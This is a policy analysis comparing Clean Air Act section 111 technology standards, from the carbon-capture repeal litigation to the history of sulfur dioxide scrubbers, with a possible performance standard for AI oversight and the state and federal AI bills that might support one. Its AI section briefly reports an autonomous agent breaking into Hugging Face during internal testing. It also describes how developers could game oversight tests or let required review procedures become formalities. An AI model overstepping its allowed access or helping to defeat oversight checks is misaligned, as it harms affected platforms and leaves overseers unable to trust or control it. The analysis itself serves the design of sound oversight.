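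Boundary Dam, Petra Nova and Plant Barry all burned coal, so their results may not apply to new gas turbines. Gas turbine exhaust is cleaner in other respects, but its carbon dioxide is less concentrated and therefore harder to separate. In *Lignite*, the D.C. Circuit let EPA apply results from one kind of boiler to another because the agency had evidence about the difference its critics had raised. A turbine limit based on coal results would need similar evidence about concentration. A court could therefore accept 90 percent capture for coal plants and reject it for turbines, or do the reverse if EPA had good turbine data.

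The 2024 finding was defensible on the evidence about coal, but close to the limit of what the D.C. Circuit's precedents allow. Engineers had operated the system at industrial scale and improved it, which satisfies the requirement that it be more than experimental. It was much less certain that plants throughout the country could meet a standard based on 90 percent capture under their worst recurring conditions, as *National Lime* requires. That uncertainty makes the 2026 finding defensible too. The phrase "adequately demonstrated" leaves room for judgment, and EPA reached opposite conclusions from a thin and mixed set of results.

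### *Loper Bright* and the advantage of a technical argument

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled the forty-year-old *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges deferred to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges still give agencies more leeway on findings of fact and on choices that Congress has left to them. Section 111 leaves such a choice to EPA by referring to a system that the Administrator "determines" has been adequately demonstrated.

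This helps to explain why EPA finalised the narrower half of its 2025 proposal. The National Law Review suggests that technical grounds may give the agency more control over the litigation, because courts give it some deference on technical questions and none on statutory interpretation. To defend the repeal it issued, EPA needs to show that it examined the evidence on capture and reached a reasonable conclusion. The broader proposal would have required it to persuade judges that the best reading of section 111 does not allow the way it has regulated carbon dioxide from power plants.

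A later administration could look at new capture projects, find that 90 percent capture is demonstrated after all, and claim the same leeway for that finding. A court ruling on what section 111 means, by contrast, would bind later administrations as well, whichever side it favoured.

The advantage is also smaller than it appears, because the challengers can turn parts of the dispute into questions of law. CATF and NRDC argue that the proposal unlawfully introduced a new standard for adequate demonstration. If EPA demanded proof that the statute does not require, such as years of operation at the full 90 percent, it misread section 111, and deference to its engineers would not fix that error. The reviewing court would first have to separate EPA's definition of "demonstrated" from its assessment of the plants.

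EPA must also explain why it changed its mind. Agencies may reverse themselves, but a court will expect a reason when the new finding contradicts facts on which the old one relied. SEJ's *Trump’s Power Plant Air Rule Revives Old Carbon Capture Dispute* (2026) predicts that the litigation will leave the administration criticising a technology it has at other times promoted and subsidised. That inconsistency could be awkward, but past support for capture is not an admission that it works at 90 percent, since governments often subsidise a technology because it is not yet ready. Official statements that particular projects had succeeded would help the challengers more.

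One legal argument in the repeal depends entirely on the technical findings. EPA argues that because plants could not achieve the capture limits, the limits would have forced many of them to close, and that forcing plants to close amounts to generation shifting. This argument fails if plants could install capture and keep running. If they could not, the limits were already unlawful, because section 111 requires a standard to be achievable. *West Virginia* therefore adds little to EPA's case on capture, though it matters more for co-firing.

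### The lawsuits and the wider repeal

Environmental and health groups challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit on 17 September 2026, within hours of its publication (*American Lung Association v. EPA*, No. 26-1238). Gopal (2026) reported the suit the next day in *Environmental and Public Health Groups Sue Over the Trump EPA’s Latest Attempt*. The challengers have publicly disputed EPA's power to repeal the limits without replacing them.

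Twenty-one states led by New York filed their own challenge on 1 October, together with Pennsylvania's governor, the District of Columbia, New York City, Chicago and Denver. They argue that EPA abandoned the limits without properly considering reasonable alternatives or the health and climate costs of more pollution, according to Boston 25 News' *States and cities sue over Trump's EPA eliminating rule that limits emissions*. The states can make this argument without proving that 90 percent capture is demonstrated. If plants could reliably capture 60 percent, or cut emissions in some cheaper way, EPA might have had to consider a weaker limit before settling on none. The argument has some force because EPA has kept the 2015 limit, which is based on partial capture, for new coal plants while leaving existing ones with no federal carbon dioxide limit.

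The states also told EPA they intend to sue over its failure to regulate many existing gas-fired plants. The repeal was due to take effect on 16 November 2026, and as of 3 November the D.C. Circuit had not ruled on its merits, according to Jones (2026), *Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States*.

Meanwhile EPA is pursuing the broader theory in a separate proposal, issued on the same day as the repeal. It would remove all remaining carbon dioxide standards for power plants, including the 2015 limit and the efficiency standards for turbines. EPA held a virtual hearing on 1 and 2 October, the comment period closed on 2 November, and Boston 25 News expects a final rule in 2027. EPA gives several reasons:

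- Section 111 covers air pollution that harms people locally or regionally, and carbon dioxide acts globally.
- Regulating it is a major question on which Congress has not clearly spoken.
- Eliminating every ton of greenhouse gas from American power plants would have almost no measurable effect on the climate, so regulation would be futile.
- The 2015 standards rested on EPA's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which the agency rescinded for motor vehicles in February 2026.

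The first two arguments concern what the statute means, so EPA can expect no deference on them. The third relies on modelling, on which EPA can expect some deference. But a court would still have to decide whether section 111 lets EPA decline to regulate a pollutant because one industry in one country emits a small share of it. American power plants produce about 3 percent of the world's climate pollution, according to KSL. Under EPA's reasoning, few single industries anywhere would be large enough to regulate.

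The proposal could also weaken a legal defense used by the companies it is meant to help. Oil and gas companies, with the federal government's support, have argued in *Suncor Energy v. County Commissioners of Boulder County* that the Clean Air Act prevents local governments from suing them over climate damage under state law. The National Law Review notes that this argument is harder to make if section 111 gives EPA no authority over the largest stationary sources of carbon dioxide. EPA replies that it would keep the power to decide which emissions meet the Act's threshold for regulation, so the Act would still displace such claims.

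If EPA completes the wider repeal and the courts uphold its reading of the statute, nobody will need to decide whether 90 percent capture is adequately demonstrated. Even a capture system that had run perfectly for a decade could not support a section 111 limit on power plant carbon dioxide unless Congress changed the law.

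## What technology standards did to invention and adoption

The D.C. Circuit let EPA base limits on controls that few plants used, partly because Congress wanted the limits to push industry towards better controls. The fullest evidence of whether the limits had that effect comes from the sulfur dioxide scrubber. Only three scrubbers were running commercially at American power plants in 1971, but engineers later fitted the technology to power stations around the world.

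### The spread of scrubbers

A typical power plant scrubber washes exhaust with a mixture of water and lime or limestone. London power stations had scrubbers as early as 1926, but American utilities preferred low-sulfur coal or tall chimneys, which spread the pollution over a wider area. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) reports that the federal government had paid for research on sulfur dioxide controls since 1955 without creating a market for them.

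In December 1971, EPA limited new plants to 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu. Depending on its coal, a plant had to remove between 0 and 85 percent of the sulfur dioxide. None of the three working scrubbers had achieved the reductions EPA wanted, but 13 companies had contracted for 17 more. These details come from Rothschild's (2024) *Brief for Amicus Curiae Professor Rachel Rothschild in Support of Respondents*. Rothschild, a legal historian, was defending EPA's carbon capture rule, but she acknowledges that other federal bodies, including the White House's environmental council, thought scrubbers were commercially unproven in 1971.

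American Electric Power, the country's largest private utility, spent $3.5 million on advertisements attacking scrubbers. Environmental Law Reporter's *Tall Stacks Versus Scrubbers* (1975) sided firmly with EPA but agreed with the utilities that scrubbers often missed the target of being available 90 percent of the time, raised the cost of electricity, and produced sludge that plants in cities had trouble disposing of. Hearing examiners in Ohio found that no scrubber on a generating unit of 100 megawatts or more had yet reached 90 percent availability for a full year. Taylor and colleagues report that deposits sometimes blocked the equipment so badly that crews cleared it with jackhammers or dynamite.

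Utilities ordered more scrubbers anyway. The industry's trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, had been a severe critic of scrubbers, but in 1975 its representative told Congress that they might be the best option at some plants.

Adler and Stawasz write that between 1971 and the end of the decade, the number of scrubber vendors grew from one to 16 and the number of power plants with scrubbers grew from three to 119. The vendor figures match those of Taylor and colleagues, but the 119 comes from a press release in which EPA (1977) counted scrubber systems that fifty companies had installed, were building or were only planning. The comparison is therefore between scrubbers working in 1971 and a later total that consisted mostly of planned ones. The table lists scrubbers in operation, using Rothschild, separately from the totals, which come from EPA, Environmental Law Reporter and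 Rothschild.

| Date | Scrubbers in operation | Total including those under construction or planned |
|---|---|---|
| 1971–72 | 3 | About 20 |
| Autumn 1973 | No figure | 44 |
| 1974 | 19 | Almost 100 by the end of the year |
| 1977 | 29 | 119 |
| End of 1978 | 46 | Nearly 150 |

Growth from 3 to 46 working scrubbers in seven years is still rapid, but scrubbers remained uncommon. EPA put the number of power plants burning coal or oil at about 970 in 1977, so even if every scrubber working in 1978 had been at a different plant, fewer than 5 percent of plants would have had one. The supply of equipment changed faster than its use, and a utility that needed a scrubber at the end of the decade could choose among many sellers.

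Section 111 was only one source of demand for scrubbers. The 1970 Act also required states to meet national air quality standards, and almost all of their plans called for continuous cuts in sulfur dioxide from existing plants. In 1974 a federal appeals court ruled that states could not generally rely on tall chimneys instead of cutting emissions, and the utilities lost in the Supreme Court two years later. Low-sulfur coal was also in short supply. A count of scrubbers therefore cannot show how many the section 111 limit alone would have led utilities to buy.

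### Patents and falling costs

Taylor and colleagues used patents to measure invention. They asked the government's main patent examiner for sulfur dioxide controls how he searched for earlier inventions, and used his categories to find 2,681 patents issued between 1887 and 1997. Inventors filed no more than four of these a year before 1970 and never fewer than 76 a year after that.

A narrower set of 1,237 patents, which the researchers found by searching titles and abstracts, peaked in 1978, 1979, 1988 and 1992. All of these years but 1988 were close to a new law or rule. In 1988, inventors apparently expected Congress to tighten the Act after a failed attempt in 1987.

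The researchers then ran a regression, a statistical test of how closely one quantity follows another. They classified each year by whether they judged that inventors were responding to government action. This variable explained 64 percent of the variation in the narrower set of patents and 39 percent in the larger one. Public research spending explained only 4 percent of the variation in the larger set.

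Costs fell as utilities gained experience. At 88 American plants with at least twelve years of scrubber operation, each doubling of the total electricity generated with scrubbers cut the cost of operation, maintenance and supervision by 17 percent. Some of the saving came from better staffing. Boiler crews typically ran the scrubbers in the late 1970s, but utilities later hired chemical engineers or trained specialist operators. For a standard 500-megawatt plant burning the same type of coal, the capital cost of a scrubber that removed 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide halved in about twenty years. By 1989 the best scrubbers removed 95 percent.

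The sludge that had led the D.C. Circuit to send back part of the 1971 rule also became easier to manage. Engineers found a chemical treatment that made it safer to store, and some later scrubbers produced gypsum that manufacturers could use in wallboard.

This evidence has several weaknesses as proof that regulation caused the improvement:

- The researchers decided when to switch their variable on, and they included the failed attempt to amend the Act in 1987. If they were influenced by knowing when patents had peaked, the 64 percent figure overstates the effect of government action.
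- They could not obtain figures for private research spending over time, and they had no similar industry without regulation to use as a comparison.
- The cost figures show that scrubbers became cheaper as utilities used them more, but other things changed during the same years, including what engineers learned from public research.
- Patents are a poor measure of what public research contributes. A government laboratory may solve a problem that helps every vendor without producing a patent of its own.

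Fifteen years of public research funding had produced few patents, so the sharp rise after 1970 is harder to explain without regulation. Nitrogen oxide controls followed a similar pattern. *Technology innovations and experience curves for nitrogen oxides control technologies* reports that innovation in Japan, Germany and the United States came only after strict rules. Each doubling of the world's coal-fired capacity with selective catalytic reduction lowered the technology's capital cost to about 86 percent of its previous level and its operating cost to 58 percent.

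Rules also affect what inventors try to improve. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2001) used plant-level data and found that requiring scrubbers before 1990 encouraged inventions that made scrubbers cheaper to run, but it found little evidence that those inventions made them remove more pollution. A utility that must meet a fixed limit saves money if its scrubber becomes cheaper to run, but gains nothing by going further below the limit. The rise in removal rates that Taylor and colleagues recorded may therefore have come more from stricter requirements than from inventors trying to make plants cleaner.

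### The case against technology standards

Law professors Bruce Ackerman and Richard Stewart argued in 1985 that technology-based limits waste money and lock in the technology that regulators base them on. Buzbee (2010), in *Clean Air Act Dynamism and Disappointments*, counts them and Ackerman's co-author William Hassler among the most sustained critics of the Clean Air Act before 1990.

A hypothetical example illustrates the argument about waste. Suppose one plant can remove sulfur dioxide for $200 a ton and another for $1,000 a ton. If a rule makes each of them remove 10,000 tons, the total cost is $12 million. If the cheaper plant removes 15,000 tons and the other 5,000, they remove the same total for $8 million. Unlike a uniform limit, a market in emission permits would encourage this division, because the second plant could pay the first to do more.

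The argument that standards freeze technology is weaker against section 111 as Congress first wrote it, because a plant could meet the limit by any means. The legal scholar David Driesen, whose work Taylor and colleagues discuss, points out that most traditional environmental rules let companies choose how to comply, which gives them a reason to look for cheaper methods. He adds that emissions trading weakens the incentive to innovate at plants with high control costs, because they can buy permits instead.

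The critics have a better case against the 1979 rule, which required at least 70 percent sulfur removal even for the cleanest coal. Cleaning coal before burning it removed less than 30 percent, so it was no longer enough to comply by itself, and patents for coal cleaning fell steeply. Taylor and colleagues think the strict rule directed research towards more effective methods. A critic could reply that it also discouraged work on a method that might have been good enough for some plants at a lower cost.

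In 1990, Congress tried the critics' remedy, tradable permits, for sulfur dioxide from power plants. Utilities mostly switched to low-sulfur coal and installed only a few scrubbers. Interest declined in dry scrubbers, which cost less but remove less pollution. Taylor and colleagues conclude that trading did not prove better than traditional rules at encouraging invention. They also acknowledge that scrubbers were already a mature technology by then, so the comparison was not an equal one.

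Trading aims to cut pollution cheaply, and low-sulfur coal did that, so a fall in invention was not necessarily a failure. Rothschild says that the 1990 programme cost a small fraction of the $10 billion a year EPA had expected, and partly credits the cheaper scrubbers that followed the earlier standards. Limits and trading may therefore have worked best in sequence, with limits creating a supply of scrubbers and trading later letting utilities use them only where they were worth the money.

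#### Old plants

As EPA argued in *Costle*, strict limits on new plants can keep old ones open. Suppose an old plant without a scrubber makes electricity for $30 a megawatt-hour, and a new one could make it for $28, plus $5 for the required scrubber. The new plant would be cleaner and more efficient, but the old plant's owner would save $3 a megawatt-hour by not replacing it. Buzbee adds that weaker rules for existing plants protect their owners from new competitors.

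This incentive kept demand for scrubbers after 1979 lower than expected, according to Taylor and colleagues. A utility could also renovate an old plant so heavily that the limits for new plants should have applied, and gamble that EPA would not enforce them. The 1990 programme dealt with the problem by including existing plants, starting with 261 generating units and later covering about 2,500.

Old plants are protected because the limits apply only to new plants, not because the limits are based on technology. A rule could avoid the problem by covering both, but it would cost more and meet more political resistance.

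#### What a regulator can administer

Howard Latin's 1985 reply to Ackerman and Stewart, "Ideal Versus Real Regulatory Efficiency", objected to comparing uniform standards as they work in practice with flexible systems as they work in theory. A regulator that adjusts requirements to each plant or region needs far more information, and companies have more opportunities to dispute that information. Wendy Wagner has defended technology standards on similar grounds, since an agency can write one without first calculating how much harm each ton of pollution causes.

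Schoenbrod's *Goals Statutes or Rules Statutes* (1982) gives this reply some support from experience. He had worked to implement the 1970 Act as a lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council, and concluded that its finely adjusted controls needed more data than science could provide, which left room for manipulation. He preferred uniform emission limits for major industries, but wanted Congress to write them instead of EPA. He mainly criticized the system of air quality goals and state plans, so his argument supports Latin on uniformity but not necessarily EPA's discretion under section 111.

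The reply is more persuasive against plant-by-plant regulation than against trading. Under a trading system, the regulator does not need to know each plant's costs, because the owners use that knowledge when deciding whether to buy permits. But someone must still set the total and measure each plant's emissions reliably. Trading is therefore practical for sulfur dioxide, where a ton from one power plant can count the same as a ton from another, but it would be much harder for a problem that nobody could measure in common units.

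Agencies are slow to revise uniform limits. Wagner and Lynn Blais describe the "ruts" into which rulemaking falls, and Buzbee attributes the delays partly to litigation and lengthy analytical requirements. EPA's twenty-year delay in revising its turbine limits is an example. During such a delay, a company may use a better control, but the law gives it no reason to cut emissions further. In this respect Ackerman and Stewart were right that a standard can hold back progress, even when it does not prescribe a particular machine.

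### Who will run the test

A company that proves a better control may be giving EPA the evidence for a stricter rule. Buzbee notes that regulated companies may avoid information that could lead to tighter controls. The incentive can be written as a simple calculation. Suppose a successful test costs *C* and brings the company benefits worth *B*, such as lower running costs. There is a probability *q* that the result leads to a stricter limit, which would cost the company *K*. Testing is worthwhile only if:

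*B > C + q × K*

An equipment vendor faces a different calculation. If a stricter limit would bring it sales worth *S*, it has reason to test whenever:

*q × S > C*

A greater chance of regulation therefore discourages the plant owner and encourages the vendor. But a plant owner that patents its own control can profit from selling it, and an owner of old plants may welcome a stricter limit that applies only to new competitors.

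The scrubber history is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. According to Rothschild, power companies were reluctant to pay for scrubber development unless the government seemed likely to require scrubbers. During the 1970s the coal industry spent ten times as much on atmospheric and ecological studies of acid rain as on scrubber development. But an unregulated utility had little use for a scrubber, so its reluctance may have had nothing to do with fear of a stricter rule. Rothschild gives no example of a company abandoning a promising test because of that fear.

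Public bodies provided much of the necessary testing. In 1972 EPA paid the engineering company Bechtel to build three 10-megawatt prototype scrubbers at the Shawnee power plant, which belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company. Taylor and colleagues describe this facility as key to the development of the scrubbers now used worldwide. From 1973 EPA also funded a conference on sulfur dioxide control where plant operators, vendors and researchers could compare results. The experts Taylor and colleagues interviewed considered the conference essential to the technology's progress.

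Public funding also creates a conflict of interest. EPA increased its research spending in the mid-1970s because utilities were still resisting scrubbers and it feared that its limit might not survive repeated court challenges. It was paying for tests whose success would help defend its own rule. Publishing the methods and data, as *Portland Cement* requires for evidence behind a limit, gives opponents a chance to find errors that a tester with a stake in the result might miss.

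Section 111(j) of the Act allows waivers for unproven controls, so a failed trial need not put a company in breach of the law. The waivers do not protect the company if the trial succeeds and EPA uses the result to justify a stricter limit. In the calculation above, they reduce the risk of running the test but leave *q × K* unchanged. Subsidies have the same limitation. The Department of Energy's $2.5 billion programme for cleaner coal technology, begun in 1985, shared the cost of demonstrations with industry, much as tax credits later did for carbon capture. Both measures still depend on a company willing to take part.

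Vendors have a stronger motive, but they cannot properly test a scrubber without attaching it to a power plant. The tests at Shawnee were possible because TVA was a public body with a working plant, so EPA did not have to persuade a private utility to host them. A law that waits for a control to be demonstrated therefore needs to ensure that someone other than the regulated company can test it, with enough money and with access to the equipment the rule will cover. For AI oversight, that equipment would be the developers' own models.

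## What an AI oversight standard would require, and who could issue it

Even if independent testers had access to developers' models, nobody would have to act on their results until a law required it. To work like section 111, that law would need a counterpart for each step EPA takes from a working control to an emission limit. State AI laws already contain some of these counterparts. The hardest to supply is the one for the emission itself, because nobody can directly count the errors that oversight has missed, whereas a meter can record the sulfur dioxide leaving a stack.

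### Translating section 111 part by part

| Section 111 | Possible AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Source category | Models above a threshold of training computation, from developers above a certain size | One model does many kinds of work, some of it inside the developer's own company |
| Emission | A serious flaw or unauthorised action that gets past oversight | Nobody counts what nobody notices |
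| System of emission reduction | An oversight method, such as AI-written critiques | A method may work less well as the model it checks improves |
| Limit | The largest share of flaws that may get through, at a stated rate of false alarms | The result depends on which flaws the testers use |
| Compliance test | Independent testers plant flaws and count how many the developer's reviewers find | Developers can prepare for the test |

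State legislatures have already defined something like a source category. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. A method that catches errors in short computer programs may be useless for checking medical advice, so a regulator could divide this category by type of work, as section 111 lets EPA distinguish "classes, types, and sizes" of plant.

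The category should also include unreleased models. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. The breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model. Two days after the disclosure, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered that breach. SB 53 is broader in this respect because it requires developers to explain how they manage risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight.

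New and existing models are harder to separate than new and existing plants. Under the U.S. Code, a plant counts as modified if a physical or operating change increases its emissions. Developers change their models often, and a change that makes a model more useful may also make its mistakes harder to find. But there is less reason to spare existing models, because a developer can usually add a reviewing step to a model already in use far more easily than a utility can fit a scrubber to an old power station. Weak-to-strong supervision is an exception, because it works during training and a developer would have to retrain the model to apply it.

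For the AI equivalent of an emission, lawmakers have mostly looked to catastrophes. SB 53 addresses single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Such incidents are too rare for a regulator to set a limit by counting them. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), none of the incidents that leading developers have recently disclosed reached that scale. Section 111 avoids a similar problem by limiting what leaves the stack, so EPA does not have to trace each illness to a particular plant. An AI standard could likewise limit the flaws that get past oversight, without requiring anyone to predict which of them would cause a disaster.

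### Measuring errors that nobody has noticed

Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 pieces of AI-written code and find 40 serious flaws. The true number could be 41 or 400. A limit on reported flaws would favour developers with careless reviewers, because those reviewers would report the fewest flaws.

Testers can avoid this by planting flaws themselves and measuring the share that reviewers catch. This is the closest equivalent to a stack test, because the testers know how many flaws they planted. They can also plant flaws that they could not have found themselves. But planted flaws may be easier to catch than the ones a model produces, just as coarse dust is easier to catch than fine dust. A developer might also train its reviewers on the kinds of flaws it expects in the test. Volkswagen cheated similarly when it programmed diesel cars to run cleaner during official emission tests.

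The share of flaws caught means little without the rate of false alarms, since a reviewer who flags everything will catch every flaw. If 10 of 1,000 pieces of code contain a serious flaw, a method that catches 90 percent of the flaws and wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound code will produce 9 correct warnings and about 50 false ones. People may stop reading the warnings once they learn that more than four in five are false. False alarms also take up reviewers' time, so a regulator should count them against the method, as the D.C. Circuit required EPA to count scrubber waste against scrubbers.

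Another measure is the accuracy of a human judge who has help from AI. Comparing it with the same judge's accuracy without help shows whether the help improves decisions. If the judge scores 80 percent with help and 78 percent without it, the help adds little. Accuracy has a serious defect as the basis for a legal limit, because a judge who approved all 1,000 pieces of code in the example above would be right 99 percent of the time and catch no flaws. Testers can correct for this by using equal numbers of sound and flawed samples, but the score still depends on the judge they hire.

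Two separate reviews of the same real work provide a partial check on whether planted flaws are realistic. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake:

*estimated total = (flaws A found × flaws B found) ÷ flaws both found*

If reviewer A finds 40 flaws, reviewer B finds 30, and 12 flaws appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Together they found 58, so about 42 remain. The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all flaws are equally hard to find. If both reviewers rely on similar AI models, they may miss the same subtle flaws, which would make the estimate too low.

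A limit would therefore work best if it set a minimum share of planted flaws caught and a maximum rate of false alarms for a stated kind of work. The other two measures are more useful for checking the evidence behind the limit.

### A limit worked out from test results

All the figures in this example are invented. A regulator tests AI-written critiques on five kinds of computer code. Testers plant 200 flaws in each kind and adjust the method so that it wrongly flags 4 percent of sound code.

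| Kind of code (invented figures) | Flaws caught | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Short scripts | 184 of 200 | 92% |
| Websites | 180 of 200 | 90% |
| Data analysis | 178 of 200 | 89% |
| Security software | 170 of 200 | 85% |
| Very large programs | 160 of 200 | 80% |
| All five | 872 of 1,000 | 87% |

The regulator wants one limit for all five kinds and derives it as follows:

1. It starts with the hardest work that developers regularly do, because *National Lime* requires a uniform limit to be achievable under the worst conditions likely to recur. That gives 80 percent, not the average of 87.
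2. It allows for luck in its own test. The standard error, a measure of how much a result varies by chance, is √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 200), or 2.8 percentage points. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors, the usual allowance for a one-in-twenty risk of overestimating, gives about 75 percent.
3. It allows for luck in the developer's compliance test. A developer whose true rate was exactly 75 percent would score below 75 in about half its tests. If those tests also use 200 flaws, a second allowance of about 5 points brings the limit down to 70 percent.
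4. It sets the maximum rate of false alarms at 5 percent, one point above the rate in its own tests. With 1,000 sound samples, this leaves about the same room for chance.

A developer must then catch at least 70 percent of planted flaws and wrongly flag no more than 5 percent of sound code. It may use critiques, debate or any other method that produces this result. A developer that catches 75 percent of flaws on average would still fail about one test in twenty by chance, so the rule should allow a retest.

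Critics could fairly call this limit lax, since it lets 30 percent of flaws through although the method missed only 13 percent on average. The regulator could vary the limit with program size, as EPA varied the sulfur dioxide limit with the type of coal. The same calculation gives a limit of about 85 percent for short scripts. The regulator could also run larger tests, because with less evidence it has to set a weaker limit to be confident that developers can meet it. If its own test and the developer's each included 2,000 flaws, and the result stayed at 80 percent, the limit for very large programs would rise from 70 to about 77 percent.

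These allowances cover only chance. They do not correct for planted flaws that are easier to catch than real ones, and they hold only if the models under review stay the same. If a new model makes subtler mistakes and the same critiques catch only 65 percent of them, every developer relying on the method will break the rule without having become less careful. Cement plants do not have this problem, because kiln dust does not become harder to catch each year. An AI regulator would have to repeat its tests with each new generation of models.

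### Numerical limits or required procedures

Section 111(h) lets EPA prescribe a design, equipment, a work practice or a way of operating instead of a numerical limit where such a limit is not feasible. Under the U.S. Code, a limit is not feasible where a plant cannot send the pollutant through a stack or similar "conveyance", where using one would break another law, or where measurement is impractical for technological or economic reasons. For example, gas leaking from hundreds of valves never passes through a single point where it could be measured, so a rule could require workers to inspect the valves and repair the leaks.

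The exception is narrow. The procedure must still reflect the best adequately demonstrated system. EPA must also allow an alternative if someone proves that it reduces emissions at least as much, and must return to a numerical limit whenever one becomes feasible.

An AI version might require a second model to criticise every change to important software, a human reviewer to read the criticism, and the developer to record the decision. Research on an oversight method would then have a more direct legal effect than under a numerical limit, because the law would prescribe the method itself.

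The argument for this approach is that AI errors resemble equipment leaks more than smokestack emissions. They occur across millions of separate uses, and for the hardest tasks nobody knows the right answer, so nobody can calculate an error rate. Researchers are developing scalable oversight for those tasks. An inspector can also check that a developer followed a procedure far more easily than she can measure how many flaws the procedure missed.

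However, subsection (h) allows a required procedure only where measurement is impractical, and planted flaws do provide a measurement, though an imperfect one. A required procedure can also become a formality. A developer could run the second model on its weakest setting and give the human reviewer two minutes to read each report, which would satisfy the rule with almost no improvement in oversight. And a procedure that works for this year's models may be outdated before the regulator can change it.

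Under the duty to accept equivalent alternatives, a developer that wants to use debate instead of critiques has to measure both to show that debate works at least as well. If no measure exists, the developer can never prove equivalence, and the required procedure becomes permanent. But if there is a reliable measure, the regulator should probably have set a numerical limit instead. Testing both methods on the same planted flaws offers some middle ground, since it may show which is better even if it does not show how many real flaws either would miss.

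The right form of standard depends on the work being overseen. A numerical limit suits work in which testers can plant realistic flaws, as they can in much computer code, while required procedures suit work that nobody can yet score, such as a long research project that a model carries out mostly alone. A developer under a numerical limit might assign its best reviewers to the annual test and neglect oversight for the rest of the year, so the regulator would also need surprise tests or some rules on daily operation. Required procedures also require measurement, because somebody must have measured how well a method works in trials before the regulator can call it demonstrated.

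### What current laws require

At the start of December 2026, no federal statute appeared to give any agency power over AI models comparable to EPA's power under section 111. In his executive order of 2 June, President Trump asked agencies to develop a voluntary arrangement under which developers would give the government early access to advanced models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Proposals for binding federal duties were still before Congress.

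Three states have gone further by passing laws on frontier models. California and New York have similar laws, and Illinois added a third in July 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. California passed a separate law on private verifiers in September.

| Law | Main duty for large developers | Does it make a demonstrated oversight method binding? |
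|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | No, developers choose their own methods |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Broadly the same as SB 53 | No |
| Illinois SB 315, framework and audits from January 2028 | Broadly the same, plus a yearly independent audit | No, the audit checks compliance |
| California SB 813 | None | No, hiring a verifier is voluntary |

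Under SB 53, a developer must describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects, including risk thresholds, outside assessment and "industry-consensus best practices", and must then do what it promised. An oversight method can therefore become binding, but only on a developer that chooses to include it, and a cautious lawyer might advise promising as little as possible. Section 111 was written to cover methods that work but that no one in the industry uses, whereas SB 53 does not require developers to discuss such methods because they are not an industry consensus.

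Illinois has the strongest of these laws because it requires an outside auditor to check each developer's compliance every year. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But the auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed its own framework, so a developer could pass while using a weak oversight method exactly as its framework describes.

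SB 813 requires a California state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Developers do not have to hire one, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). But they have a modest reason to do so, because an audit under one of the recognised standards is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

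### The pending federal bills

The proposal most like section 111 is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks within 180 days and review them at least once a year. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), each violation could cost a developer up to $1 million per day.

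The Under Secretary might try to make a demonstrated oversight method one of those minimum requirements. The bill does not clearly allow or forbid this. Its list of subjects is only a minimum, so she could add to it. But like SB 53, the bill relies on existing practice, since developers would have to explain how they incorporate "widely-accepted" approaches and methods. Trahan's office also calls the rulemaking power "narrow", and a developer challenging an ambitious rule would quote that word in court.

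The bill's system of private verifiers offers another route. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. A verifier applying for a licence must submit its proposed measures and methods, and the Under Secretary may grant the licence only if she finds every element of the plan adequate. She could refuse a plan that ignored a proven way to test oversight, so the largest developers would face that test even though no regulation named it. But a developer with mediocre oversight could still pass if the verifier expected large benefits from its model, because the verifier judges whether the developer's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

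Other proposals focus on stopping dangerous models:

- The American AI Security Act would require developers to submit models to the National Security Agency before release. The review would last 30 days, with one possible extension of the same length, and developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations.
- The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.
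- A draft bill from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, would require Commerce to ask a federal judge to halt a model, according to Baker Botts.
- Senate negotiators want a power to block unsafe models and a duty of care for AI companies, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports.
- Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed charter system would require federal approval of high-risk systems before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that it is a framework and not yet a bill.

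Congress could enact both a performance standard like those under section 111 and a power to block individual models, but the two are very different. The standard would apply to every developer in a category and be based on what a known method can achieve, whereas a decision to block a model would depend on how dangerous that model is.

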